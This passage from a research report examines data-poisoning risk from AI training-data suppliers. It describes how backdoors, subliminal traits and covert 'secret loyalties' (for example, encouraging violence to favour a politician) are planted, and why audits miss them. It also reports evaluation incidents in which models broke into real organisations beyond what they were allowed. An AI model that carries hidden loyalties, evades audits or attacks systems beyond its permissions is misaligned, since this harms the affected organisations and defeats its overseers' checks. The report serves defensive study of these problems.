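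Sharing a base model greatly helps subliminal learning but is not strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran thousands of trials with small language models. In one family of models, 97% of students that shared the teacher's base model succeeded, meaning that they named the teacher's animal more readily than every student in a comparison group trained on ordinary numbers. The median increase in the probability of naming the animal was 35.3 percentage points among these successful students. When the teacher and student had started from different random parameters and read their training text in a different order, 19% of students succeeded, with a median increase of 0.8 points. The largest increase between such unrelated models was 61.1 points, so strong transfer is rare but possible.

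More dangerous traits can also pass between models this way. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. They then trained a student on the teacher's number lists, which contained no names or French. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none with men's names. In another test, the number lists came from a teacher that cheated at chess. Its students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

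In both tests, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which a supplier of ordinary text wouldn't normally provide. Dubiński and colleagues also transferred the French backdoor with text alone, but they used 4.5 million number lists instead of 90,000.

These experiments matter most to a developer whose base model is public, because a dishonest supplier can download it and use it as the teacher. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording which model wrote each piece of AI-generated data, and taking special care with text from the model the developer is training. Such records are unreliable when a supplier's workers paste in chatbot answers.

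Researchers disagree about how often subliminal learning would happen by accident. Nief and colleagues call it fragile and found that it disappeared when they adjusted all the student model's parameters instead of training a small add-on with LoRA, a common method that takes less compute. Tang and colleagues still observed it when they adjusted all the parameters.

The fragility also makes the effect harder to test for. Nief and colleagues' student model answered "wolf" 50.4% of the time when its standing instructions were the same as in training, but only 12.9% of the time when they were left blank. Validation questions that use different instructions from the training data could therefore miss most of the effect.

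Checking the training data directly also has limits. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that poisoned data can get past filters even when the defender knows exactly how the attack works.

### Secret loyalties

A secretly loyal model covertly works for a particular person, company or government, called its principal. The essay *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* explains that an attacker planting a backdoor chooses both the trigger and the behaviour, while one planting a secret loyalty only has to choose a goal. The model then works out what would serve that goal in each situation. For example, a model that helps a ministry compare bids might favour its principal's company only when two bids are close and nobody would question the choice. Testers have no fixed trigger to look for, and the model could answer every test question correctly.

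Researchers disagree about how well audits can find secret loyalties. A black-box audit tests a model only through its inputs and outputs, while a white-box audit also examines its parameters and internal signals. Banerjee and Aarne consider black-box tests inadequate on their own and unlikely to uncover backdoors or sophisticated secret loyalties.

Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought was more optimistic about current models. In *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (January 2026), a research note he describes as rough, he writes that black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty today, though this may change as models get better at keeping secrets. He considers loyalties activated by a password very hard to catch even now.

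In a May test, Lamerton and Roger trained Qwen models of three sizes to encourage violence or sabotage that would benefit a particular politician, but only when the user already held extreme views that favoured that politician. The models did so in about 70% of conversations that met these conditions, and almost never when the user held different views or the conversation was about another politician.

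The researchers then tried five black-box methods, including asking the models directly and writing the beginning of a confession for them to complete. None of the methods found the loyalty, even when the auditor knew what kind of user would activate it. When the auditor knew which politician to ask about, the best method succeeded on 17% of attempts with one of the models. An automated auditing agent also could not reliably tell the trained models from untrained ones unless it knew both the kind of user and the politician.

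This is a serious problem for black-box audits, but it doesn't quite refute Davidson. He was mainly thinking of a loyalty that operates all the time, which gives an auditor many more chances to see it. Lamerton and Roger's models behaved normally with nearly everyone, so their loyalty was closer to one that needs a password. Lamerton and Roger also used only 30 replies for each combination of model, method and level of knowledge, and their largest model had 32 billion parameters.

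Planting a loyalty may require a lot of data. The training set had about 60,000 conversations, whereas the simple sunset backdoor worked every time after fewer than 900 examples. A larger training set gives a developer more chances to spot poisoned examples in the data itself. Lamerton and Roger asked another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to rate random samples of 100 training conversations. When about 3% of the data was poisoned, it rated three conversations at its highest level of concern, one of which was poisoned. A more careful attacker could write less obvious examples.

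### Tests that look for faults on purpose

Developers can improve their chances of finding hidden contamination by writing validation questions that test for particular faults, instead of sampling ordinary requests. For secret loyalties, *How Secret Loyalty Differs* suggests listing the governments, companies and people that an attacker might plausibly serve, then testing for each. A developer could ask a model to compare two companies' bids, then swap the companies' names and check whether the model still favors the same company.

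Even if the list of possible principals is manageable, there may be many more situations to test. With 50 possible principals, 100 situations that might activate the loyalty, and 20 test conversations for each combination, a developer would need 100,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider a full search impractical and recommend starting with the most plausible threats.

An AI agent can choose its questions as it goes along. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works on 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit to it. The behaviours included flattering users and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An investigator, again Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. An audit succeeded if any guess was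 right.

| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Records of conversations from an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| A way to alter the model's internal signals to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Many generated openings that the model had to continue as its own reply | 51.6% |
| Many generated prompts that made the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
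| Many generated passages of plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |

The last two tools take the model out of its usual role as an assistant, which may reveal what it hides in that role. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and the investigator rarely discovered this through ordinary chat. When a tool made a version of that model write the user's side of the conversation, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator followed this up and identified the behaviour in 14 of 16 attempts.

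Audit success varied widely between models. Audits succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and 22.2% of the time on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and then received stronger training against confessing. For the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. This is discouraging for developers who buy fine-tuning data, because suppliers often deliver example conversations.

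If a training supplier has a 5% chance of being compromised, a 58% detection rate would still leave a 2.1% chance that the supplier is compromised and the developer misses the contamination. Detection would also be harder in practice than in the experiment, which counted a success if any one of the investigator's ten guesses was right. A developer would have to investigate all ten without knowing whether the model had a hidden behaviour at all. However, the investigator was a small model from 2025 that often failed to use its tools, so a stronger one might do better.

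### Looking inside the model

White-box methods, which examine a model's internal signals, might reveal a backdoor that its answers don't show. Banerjee and Aarne say these methods can often find backdoors that black-box tests miss, and recommend running both at every stage of training. One white-box method is a probe, a small program trained to recognise a pattern in the signals. Lamerton and Roger cite earlier work in which simple probes detected models with planted backdoors, but they didn't try white-box methods on their own secretly loyal models.

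White-box tools gave mixed results in *AuditBench*. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by nearly four percentage points on models with the stronger training against confessing, partly because false leads distracted the investigator. In one favourable case, the investigator discovered a model's secret bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting, and in 8 of 16 with a tool that breaks internal signals down into recognisable concepts. However, two of the black-box tools each revealed it in 15 of 16.

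*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to identify a trait that a student model picked up subliminally. The method examines how fine-tuning changed the model's parameters and does not require seeing the training data, which would be useful when the data looks harmless. According to Forethought, it is still an open question whether white-box methods can find a password-triggered loyalty without knowing the password.

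### Comparing models with and without a supplier

A developer can train one model on all its data and another on everything except supplier A's, then give both the same prompts. Any improvement from a new training method affects both models, so it can't mask the damage from A's data. The developer can compare recommendations, tone and internal signals as well as accuracy. Doing this for every supplier takes many training runs, but repeating fine-tuning takes much less compute than repeating pretraining.

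Comparison with a clean model also prevents false accusations. When Lamerton and Roger's auditing agent knew both the politician and the kind of user to imitate, it got loyal-looking replies in 40% of conversations with the smallest trained model and 70% with the untrained version. An auditor who saw only the untrained model might have concluded that someone had tampered with it.

Comparing a model's internal signals before and after fine-tuning may depend less on happening to try the right prompts. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which an AI agent that made this comparison identified the subject of the training data much more accurately than agents that could only ask questions. That study used narrow training sets, which leave clear traces. The contents of a vendor's data on many subjects would probably be harder to identify.

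The developer should remove A's data from the full mixture rather than test it alone, because clean data can bring out a backdoor, as it did in the German-language experiment. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) gives another example, using programming answers that cheat to pass an automatic test, paired with instructions to treat passing as the only goal. A model trained on these examples alone misbehaved in around 7% of its replies, about as often as a model without this training. When the cheating answers made up 20% of a mixture with clean ones, the rate rose to 16% under the instructions to pass at any cost, but didn't change under ordinary instructions. A developer comparing the two models would therefore have to try both kinds of instructions to notice the difference.

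## When two suppliers are not independent

Most of the calculations so far have assumed that suppliers are compromised independently. With p = 5%, the chance that two particular suppliers are both compromised is then 0.25%. If half of each supplier's compromises also affect the other, the chance is about 2.5%, ten times as high. Voting and separate validation then protect a developer much less than in the earlier calculations.

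### What independence means

Two suppliers are independent if learning that one is compromised doesn't change the chance that the other is. If vendor B has a 5% chance of being compromised, that chance must still be 5% after the developer discovers that vendor A's data is bad.

Suppliers with different owners may send their work to the same subcontractor, so a developer can't establish that two suppliers are independent by checking who owns them. Separate contracts don't establish it either, because one company may operate under several names. Scale AI, for example, has recruited workers through platforms called Remotasks and Outlier, which a buyer might take for separate companies. Even data that looks completely different can come from one source. One supplier might sell captioned photos and the other questions and answers, both taken from the same website.

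Suppliers can also be independent in one respect and not in another. Two labelling firms with separate staff that use the same cloud provider may make unrelated mistakes, but a break-in at that provider could expose them both.

### How suppliers can fail together

Suppose some freelance labellers work for both A and B. If they think "photos of cats" excludes cats in the background, their validation labels for B will agree with their mistaken training labels for A. The harm depends on how much of the labelling they do. If they label 10% of B's photos, the other 90% can still expose the mistake. But even one shared labeller can cause a leak by seeing B's validation questions and reusing them in work for A.

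Even if two suppliers share no workers, workers at both may paste in answers from the same chatbot. The wording will vary, but the chatbot's mistakes will appear in both datasets. Both datasets might also contain hidden traits of the kind that one model can pass to another through lists of numbers.

If two suppliers copy the same websites, their datasets share those websites' faults. An attacker who buys an expired domain that both suppliers copy from can put a false caption into both datasets. If the suppliers copied the site on different dates, comparing their versions may reveal a recent change, but not an error that has been there for years.

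Shared software is harder to avoid. The Next Web reported that LiteLLM, the library through which intruders reached Mercor, was present in an estimated 36% of cloud environments, so two unrelated data vendors could easily both have used it. Even so, a flaw in shared software leads to contamination at both vendors only if an intruder alters the data at each one, and a thief looking for passwords may have no reason to.

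An attacker who wants to harm a particular developer can make that developer's suppliers dependent even if they have nothing else in common. After breaking into A, this attacker has a reason to break into B too, because B's validation data might reveal the damage. Suppose such attackers cause a fifth of A's compromises and also get into B in half of those cases. In the other four fifths, B has its usual 5% risk. If A is compromised, the chance that B is also compromised is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 14%.

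### The common-cause calculation

Engineers have studied this problem in nuclear power stations, where a single flood could disable several backup pumps. The International Atomic Energy Agency defines common cause failures as multiple failures "from shared root causes". Safety studies have found that such failures are the main reason backup systems in nuclear plants are unavailable.

A simple way to estimate the risk is to assume that a fraction β of each supplier's compromises come from events that affect both suppliers. The chance of such an event is βp. Each supplier also has a (1 − β)p chance of being compromised separately, so the chance that this happens to both is ((1 − β)p)². The total chance that both are compromised is approximately

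βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The last column of this table applies the same assumption to separate validation with a 90% detection rate.

| β, with p = 5% | Chance that both are compromised | Chance that B is compromised if A is | Chance of undetected contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 5% | 0.73% |
| 10% | 0.70% | 14% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 2.6% | 51% | 2.8% |
| 100% | 5% | 100% | 5% |

Separate validation is still worth having when β is 10%, since the risk with one supplier that hides everything would be 5%. When β is 50%, separate validation removes less than half of that 5% risk.

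Common causes also limit the benefit of adding suppliers. With nine independent suppliers, the chance that more than half are compromised is about 0.003%. If 10% of each supplier's compromises come from events that affect all nine, the chance is about 0.5%, or 150 times higher. With five suppliers and the same 10% share, it is about 0.6%, so the four extra suppliers reduce it only slightly. Adding more suppliers cannot reduce it below βp, the probability of an event that compromises all of them.

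Safer suppliers reduce the total risk, but common causes then make up more of what remains. If each supplier has a 1% chance of being compromised (p) and 10% of that risk comes from common causes (β), the chance that two suppliers are both compromised is about 0.11%. That is about 11 times the chance if the suppliers were independent. With p = 5% and the same β, it is less than three times.

The formula assumes that a shared event always affects every supplier. Engineers also use a more detailed version with separate fractions for events that affect two components, three components and so on. The international safety standard IEC 61508 includes a method for estimating β for industrial equipment. There doesn't seem to be an established equivalent for data suppliers, so the values of 10% and 50% are only illustrations.

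### Programs written separately

Software engineers once hoped that programs written by separate teams would be independent. In N-version programming, several teams each write their own version of the same program without consulting each other. A computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer, much as a developer might have nine models vote.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this idea in a 1984 experiment, published in full in 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other.

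Each program first had to pass 200 randomly generated tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests wouldn't filter out the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million more inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have produced about 126 shared failures. The difference was about 100 standard deviations, so Knight and Leveson rejected independence for these programs.

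About half of the faults turned up in more than one program. For example, the programs had to check whether three points lay on a straight line, which is true if the angle at one of the points is zero or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Contact between the students is an unlikely explanation, because the shared faults that the researchers first examined all involved programs from both universities.

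Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. This would affect data suppliers too. If accountants often misunderstand a particular tax rule, the accountants at A and B may both get it wrong, even if the firms share no workers, software or sources.

The experiment drew strong criticism from Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading supporter of N-version programming, and some of his former students. They argued that the student programs were small, had been developed casually, and needed more testing. They also said that a more disciplined experiment at UCLA had found few identical faults.

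In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson wrote that the UCLA experiment hadn't tested for independence. Counting identical faults isn't enough, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They also noted that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that had reported failure rates.

Knight and Leveson's best evidence was a later NASA study, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. Its 20 programs came from four universities, and the programmers used methods close to UCLA's. According to Knight and Leveson, its results were also inconsistent with independent failures, and one of their critics had taken part in the study.

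Both experiments nevertheless found that voting helped a lot. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, a single program failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, while a group of three failed on 0.004%, about 17 times less often. If failures had been independent, the group would have failed roughly 600 times less often. A β of only about 5% or 6% in the common-cause formula, adapted for three programs, is enough to account for the difference. Using several suppliers can therefore be worthwhile even if they aren't independent, but multiplying their risks together would underestimate the combined risk.

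### Language models that make the same mistakes

Programmers have begun experimenting with N-version programming again because language models can write many versions of a program cheaply, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Whether this works depends partly on how often different models make the same mistakes. The value of a second data supplier also depends partly on this if its workers use chatbots.

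In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues measured how often more than 350 models made the same mistakes. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has four options and both models choose a wrong one at random, they will match only a third of the time. Models from the same company tended to make similar mistakes, and so did the larger and more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

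*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. When one model judged others, it favoured those that made mistakes similar to its own. This is a problem for a developer that uses one model to write training answers and another to grade the results.

Suppose A's and B's workers use chatbots to answer four-option questions, and each chatbot is right 80% of the time. The developer keeps only the answers on which the two firms agree:

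- If both firms use the same chatbot and it always gives the same answer, the firms agree on a wrong answer for 20% of the questions.
- If they use different chatbots that make mistakes on unrelated questions, both are wrong on 4% of the questions. If they choose the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, the firms agree on a wrong answer for 2.4% of all questions.
- If they choose their wrong answers at random, the figure is 1.3%.

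The real figure for two different chatbots is probably above 2.4%, because a question that is hard for one is often hard for the other. Using a second chatbot would still be much safer than using the same one twice.

Both studies tested models much weaker than today's, mostly on questions with a fixed set of answers. It isn't clear how similar the mistakes of current models would be in the long expert answers that data vendors sell.

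### Overlap in the data industry

Data workers often have more than one employer. In 2017 the International Labour Organization surveyed workers on five online platforms that offer small paid tasks, such as labelling data. About half had worked on more than one platform in the previous month.

Suppliers could overlap even more on expert work, because fewer people can do it. Sherman asks whether too few companies supply training data on cybersecurity. Even if many companies do, they may recruit from the same small group of specialists.

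Subcontracting can hide the overlap even from the vendors. In the Chinese fraud described earlier, layers of subcontractors separated the buyer from the students who did the work. If a second vendor had subcontracted a validation order in the same way, the same students could have filled it without either vendor knowing.

Workers also began using chatbots soon after ChatGPT appeared. In 2023 Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to summarise medical research. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers used a language model. In a follow-up experiment the figure was about 30%. Asking workers not to use chatbots and making it harder to copy and paste cut this by about half. The chatbot-assisted summaries were of high quality but unusually similar to one another.

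Zhang, Xu and Alvero found a similar level of use in a study published in 2025. Of the people they recruited through an online research platform, 34% said they had used a language model to help answer open-ended survey questions.

These figures come from low-paid online tasks and older chatbots. Companies that sell expert data pay more and may supervise their workers more closely, but newer chatbots can do more of the work and their use may be harder to detect. Chatbot use among expert data workers could therefore be higher or lower than these figures.

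### One testing company and four AI developers

In the summer of 2026, several AI developers discovered that they had been relying on the same faulty tests. Irregular, a security company, measures how well unreleased models can hack by having them break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Some of these exercises were connected to the internet when they were not supposed to be, and models from at least four developers broke into real organisations.

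Two of the developers have published their own accounts. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, six of which affected three organisations in total. Anthropic attributes the internet access to a misunderstanding with Irregular. OpenAI (2026) wrote that Irregular had told it about a misconfiguration and about related incidents involving other labs in the same testing environment.

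Meta also said that Irregular had mistakenly given one of Meta's models internet access, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, as Sabin (2026) reported in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*. Irregular told Sabin that the Gemini incident involved the same security issues as the others.

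Irregular's account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, confirms that several customers were affected and says their disclosures all concern one underlying issue. Both the supplier and its customers therefore provide good evidence of a common cause.

The accounts differ on how far the fault extended. Irregular traces it to a single exercise, in which the name of the fictional company happened to match a real internet domain. Anthropic describes three exercises. In one, its model attacked the company with the matching name. In another, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. In the third, a model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one. Unlike the matching name, the unintended internet access can explain all three incidents.

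The fault was hard to notice because it rarely caused trouble. Irregular says incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Anthropic's earliest incidents happened in April, but it didn't find them until July, when it checked its records after OpenAI disclosed a separate break-in. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI two days later.

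In early August, Irregular declined to say whether other customers were affected, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. Google's involvement became public about six weeks later. Irregular says it notified all the relevant labs in late July, so Google probably knew well before the public did. But a company deciding in August whether to hire Irregular could not have learned the full extent of the problem from public information.

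Irregular was supplying tests, and these accounts describe break-ins rather than contaminated data, but the case shows how a shared supplier can undermine a comparison. If the developers had compared how their models behaved in the exercises, similar results might have reassured them, even though the same fault affected them all.

Using a different testing organisation wouldn't necessarily have prevented the problem. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had a separate incident in July in which models went beyond the systems they were allowed to attack. OpenAI says the institute had deliberately turned on internet access but hadn't told the models what they were allowed to use it for. The two testers made different mistakes in the same difficult part of the job, which resembles what happened to Knight and Leveson's students.

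### What a buyer can check

Sherman recommends that AI developers "Know Your Supplier", which includes checking that suppliers have suitable security measures. To judge independence, a developer also has to compare suppliers with each other. For nuclear plants, the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, looks for groups of components that have the same purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. A data buyer could use a list like this one:

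| What to compare | What to ask each supplier for | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Subcontractors | Every firm involved, including the one that employs the workers, and notice of any changes | Work that a subcontractor passes on secretly |
| Workers | A way to count the people who work for both suppliers | People who use several identities or share an account |
| AI models | The models that workers and automated checks use | Chatbot answers that workers paste in against the rules |
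| Original sources | Websites and public datasets, with the dates of copying | Different websites that copied the same text |
| Software | Programs and online services that can alter the data | Tools used further up the supply chain |

Suppliers may refuse to give a buyer their workers' names. A neutral third party could compare the suppliers' payment or identity records and report only how many people appear in both. If 60 people work for both suppliers, the developer could ask that those 60 work on only the training data or only the validation data. Comparing email addresses would be easier but less reliable, because one person can have several.

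Almost any two companies share some software, so the developer should concentrate on shared tools that can change data at both, such as a labelling program rather than a payroll service. Contracts can also require suppliers to report security incidents promptly, including those that another customer discovered first.

A developer can test for shared mistakes by giving both suppliers the same 1,000 questions and checking their answers against a trusted reference set. If each supplier gets 50 questions wrong and the mistakes are independent, they should both be wrong on only two or three. If they are both wrong on 20, their mistakes are related, but perhaps only because some questions are hard, so the developer should also look at the wrong answers. If both suppliers give the same strange wrong answer, especially one that a popular chatbot also gives, they probably share a source.

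This test works best for common, honest mistakes, and it can't predict a break-in.

A developer that finds overlap can often reduce it. Knight and Leveson note that hardware designers look for ways in which backup systems could fail together, then change the designs, rather than relying on chance to make the systems different. A developer could similarly choose a validation supplier that employs its own staff, bars them from using the chatbots that the training supplier's workers use, and collects its material from different websites.

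The developer still can't learn β from experience, because joint compromises are too rare. If p is 5% a year, two independent suppliers would both be compromised about once in 400 years. With a β of 10%, that would happen about once in 142 years. Ten years without a joint compromise would therefore give the developer almost no evidence about which figure was right.

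## Identifying the bad supplier and removing its data

The argument for separate validation depends on the developer being able to act on a warning. Suppose a model trained on vendor A's cat photos scores badly on vendor B's. The developer has to find out whether A's data is at fault and, if so, remove its effects from the model.

### What a disagreement means

A's labels may be wrong, B's may be wrong, or both may be right but describe different kinds of photos. If A photographs pets indoors and B photographs farm cats at night, a model trained on A's photos may do badly on B's even though every label is correct.

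Such differences can be large. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) further trained separate copies of one language model on different kinds of text. The original model scored 55.9% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, while the copy trained on computer code scored 29.5% and the copy trained on news scored 36.4%. The researchers had filtered the code for quality, but its content had little to do with the exam.

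Most warnings could be false alarms. Suppose vendors A and B each independently have a 5% chance of being compromised, contamination at either one produces a warning 90% of the time, and honest differences produce a warning 20% of the time when both vendors' data is clean. About 67% of warnings are then false alarms, and A's data is contaminated in only about 17% of warnings.

The NSA guidance on models already in use suggests that a slow decline in performance probably comes from ordinary changes in the input data, while an abrupt one is more likely to come from an attack. A developer could apply this to a vendor's monthly deliveries. But new instructions or a new team of workers can also cause a sudden change, and a patient attacker can cause a gradual one.

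The simplest next step is to look at the photos the model got wrong. If most of them show cats in the background, someone will soon notice that A and B follow different rules. This works less well for expert answers, where the developer may not know who is right.

A third vendor, C, can help. The developer trains one model on each vendor's photos and tests each model on unseen photos from all three. The results might look like this:

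| Model trained on | Score on A's photos | Score on B's photos | Score on C's photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's photos | 97% | 80% | 80% |
| B's photos | 80% | 97% | 96% |
| C's photos | 80% | 96% | 97% |

Vendor A's data differs from B's and C's. If each vendor has an independent 5% chance of being compromised, A alone being compromised is 19 times as likely as B and C both being compromised while A is not. The ratio falls to about seven if 10% of B's and C's compromises come from events that affect them both.

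The majority can be wrong without any attack. B's and C's accountants might both use last year's tax rules while A's use the new ones. A small trusted reference set can show which vendors are right, because it doesn't depend on how many of them agree. It has to include questions about the rule in dispute.

### Retraining without one supplier

When a developer has pooled data from eight suppliers and the model has a fault, it can look for the source by leaving out one supplier at a time:

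1. Write a test that shows the fault clearly, such as 500 questions that the model gets wrong.
2. Remove supplier 1's data and train a new model on the other seven suppliers' data, with the same settings as before.
3. Give the new model the test.
4. Put supplier 1's data back, remove supplier 2's, and repeat until each supplier has been left out once.
5. Compare the eight results. If the fault disappears only when supplier 6's data is missing, supplier 6 is the likely source.

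Training involves chance, so two models trained on identical data differ slightly. *LoRIF* (2026) controls for this when removing single examples by starting both models from the same random parameters, training them on the remaining data in the same order, and averaging the results over several starting points. A developer should also train a model with a random eighth of the data missing, to check that any change after removing a supplier's data doesn't come merely from having less data.

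If exactly one of the eight suppliers is at fault, and the fault shows clearly in every run that includes its data, the developer can find that supplier with three retrainings instead of eight. The first run leaves out suppliers 1 to 4. If the fault disappears, the source is one of those four, and otherwise it is one of the other four. Two more runs narrow the four candidates to two and then to one. For n suppliers this takes about log₂ n runs, so 64 suppliers need six runs instead of 64.

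The three runs for eight suppliers can take place at the same time. The first leaves out suppliers 1, 2, 3 and 4, the second leaves out 1, 2, 5 and 6, and the third leaves out 1, 3, 5 and 7, so each supplier is missing from a different combination of runs. If the fault disappears in the first and third runs but not the second, the source is supplier 3.

The shortcut is unreliable when the fault is faint. If the developer reads each run correctly 90% of the time, all three readings are correct only 73% of the time. Doing each run three times and taking the majority result raises this to 92%, but it takes nine runs, which is more than leaving out each supplier once would take. Removing half the data also changes the model in many other ways, which can hide a small fault.

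The shortcut also fails if two suppliers have the same fault. Suppose suppliers 2 and 7 have both planted the same backdoor. The developer removes suppliers 1 to 4 in the first run, only 5 and 6 in the second, and only 7 in the third. The backdoor remains each time because at least one of the two is still included, so the developer wrongly blames supplier 8. One more run without supplier 8 would reveal the mistake. Leaving out suppliers one at a time would also fail, because the backdoor would remain in all eight runs, but the developer would not blame the wrong supplier.

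When a fault depends on data from a combination of suppliers, a developer may blame an innocent one. In the experiment with lists of numbers, the model answered Michael in German only after training on both the poisoned lists and the clean ones. If the two sets of lists had come from different suppliers, removing either set would have stopped the German answers, so the developer would have had to examine both to tell which was poisoned.

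### Estimating a supplier's influence

Data attribution tries to estimate, without retraining, how a model would behave if a given example had been left out of its training data. The simplest methods compare gradients, and give an example a high score if training on it would push the model's parameters in the same direction as making the faulty answer more likely. Influence functions, an older and more elaborate method, also account for how strongly the rest of the data constrains the parameters. A developer could add up the scores of each supplier's examples and investigate the supplier with the highest total.

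Adding up the scores of individual documents can understate their combined effect. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) points out that removing one example from a cluster may change little even when removing the whole cluster would change a lot. If 250 documents teach the same backdoor, each may look unimportant because the other 249 still teach it. When the researchers removed groups of up to 25% of the training data, the estimates tended to be too small but still rose and fell with the real effects, which would be good enough for ranking suppliers.

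The result may not hold for large models. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) found group estimates fairly accurate for small neural networks and poor for large, complex ones. Methods have improved since, but their accuracy is hard to check. *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) explains that the rigorous test, retraining without each example, takes too much compute to repeat for large language models, so researchers often judge attribution by how useful it is for other tasks. *LoRIF* did compare its estimates with retraining, but on GPT2-small, a tiny model by current standards, and with 50 removed examples.

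*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) tested attribution by teaching language models invented facts, so the researchers knew exactly which documents had taught each one. Redundant and distracting documents both made attribution less accurate. Redundancy is a problem for a developer that orders the same kind of work from every supplier, as voting requires, because the suppliers' data will contain many near-repetitions.

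For now, attribution is better for choosing which supplier's data to leave out first than for deciding which supplier is responsible. The developer can then check the leading suspect by retraining once without that supplier's data. Attribution also needs an example of the fault to trace, so it can't find the source of a backdoor that nobody has triggered.

### Retraining from scratch

Once the developer knows which supplier is at fault, the surest remedy is to delete that supplier's data and train a new model on the rest. The new model isn't trained on the deleted data, so the developer doesn't have to undo its effects.

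Removing the bad supplier's data works only if the developer deletes all the bad data. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports experiments in which manipulating 1% of the training data damaged a model, and retraining didn't remove the damage even after researchers deleted 80% of the manipulated examples. The pretraining experiments with 250 documents suggest why. If an attacker plants 1,250 poisoned documents and the developer deletes 1,000, the remaining 250 may be enough to plant the backdoor again.

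A developer that knows which items came from the bad supplier can delete them all without having to identify the poisoned ones. This removes every poisoned item from that supplier, along with many good examples. If eight suppliers provide equal amounts of data, the developer loses an eighth of it.

### Models designed for deletion

Developers can make removal easier by planning for it before training. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed a method called SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. They designed it for people who ask a company to delete their personal data. Like the voting method described earlier, it trains a separate model on each part of the data, called a shard, and combines the models' answers. It adds a faster way to delete an example:

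1. Divide each shard into slices. Train the shard's model on the first slice, then on the first two, and so on, saving a copy before adding each new slice.
2. To delete an example, go back to the copy saved before its slice was added, and retrain that one model from there without the example.

With S shards of R slices each, deleting one example can be up to (R + 1)S/2 times faster than retraining everything, or 510 times faster for 20 shards of 50 slices. The measured gains were much smaller because the researchers deleted several examples scattered across the data. Deleting eight examples from a dataset of shopping records was 4.63 times faster, and deleting 18 house-number photos from another dataset was 2.45 times faster. Both models lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a harder image dataset, deleting 39 examples was only 1.36 times faster, and accuracy fell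 by 19.45 points. Starting from a model already trained on other images cut that loss to about two points.

As with voting, the data should be split into shards by supplier. The developer can then remove a supplier without retraining, by leaving that supplier's model out of the vote. A developer that already trains one model per supplier for voting can do this with no extra work.

Slices could also help a developer that wants only one model. The developer could add suppliers' data in stages, starting with the most trusted supplier and saving a copy of the model before each stage. If the last supplier added turns out to be bad, the developer can return to the last saved copy, but if the first is bad, it has to start training again.

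Shi and colleagues designed FlexOlmo so that several data owners could contribute to one language model and withdraw later. They started with a 7-billion-parameter model trained on public web text. For each of seven other datasets, they froze this model and trained an extra module alongside it. A router selects which modules process each token. Because no module learns from another module's dataset, deleting a module removes the influence of its data.

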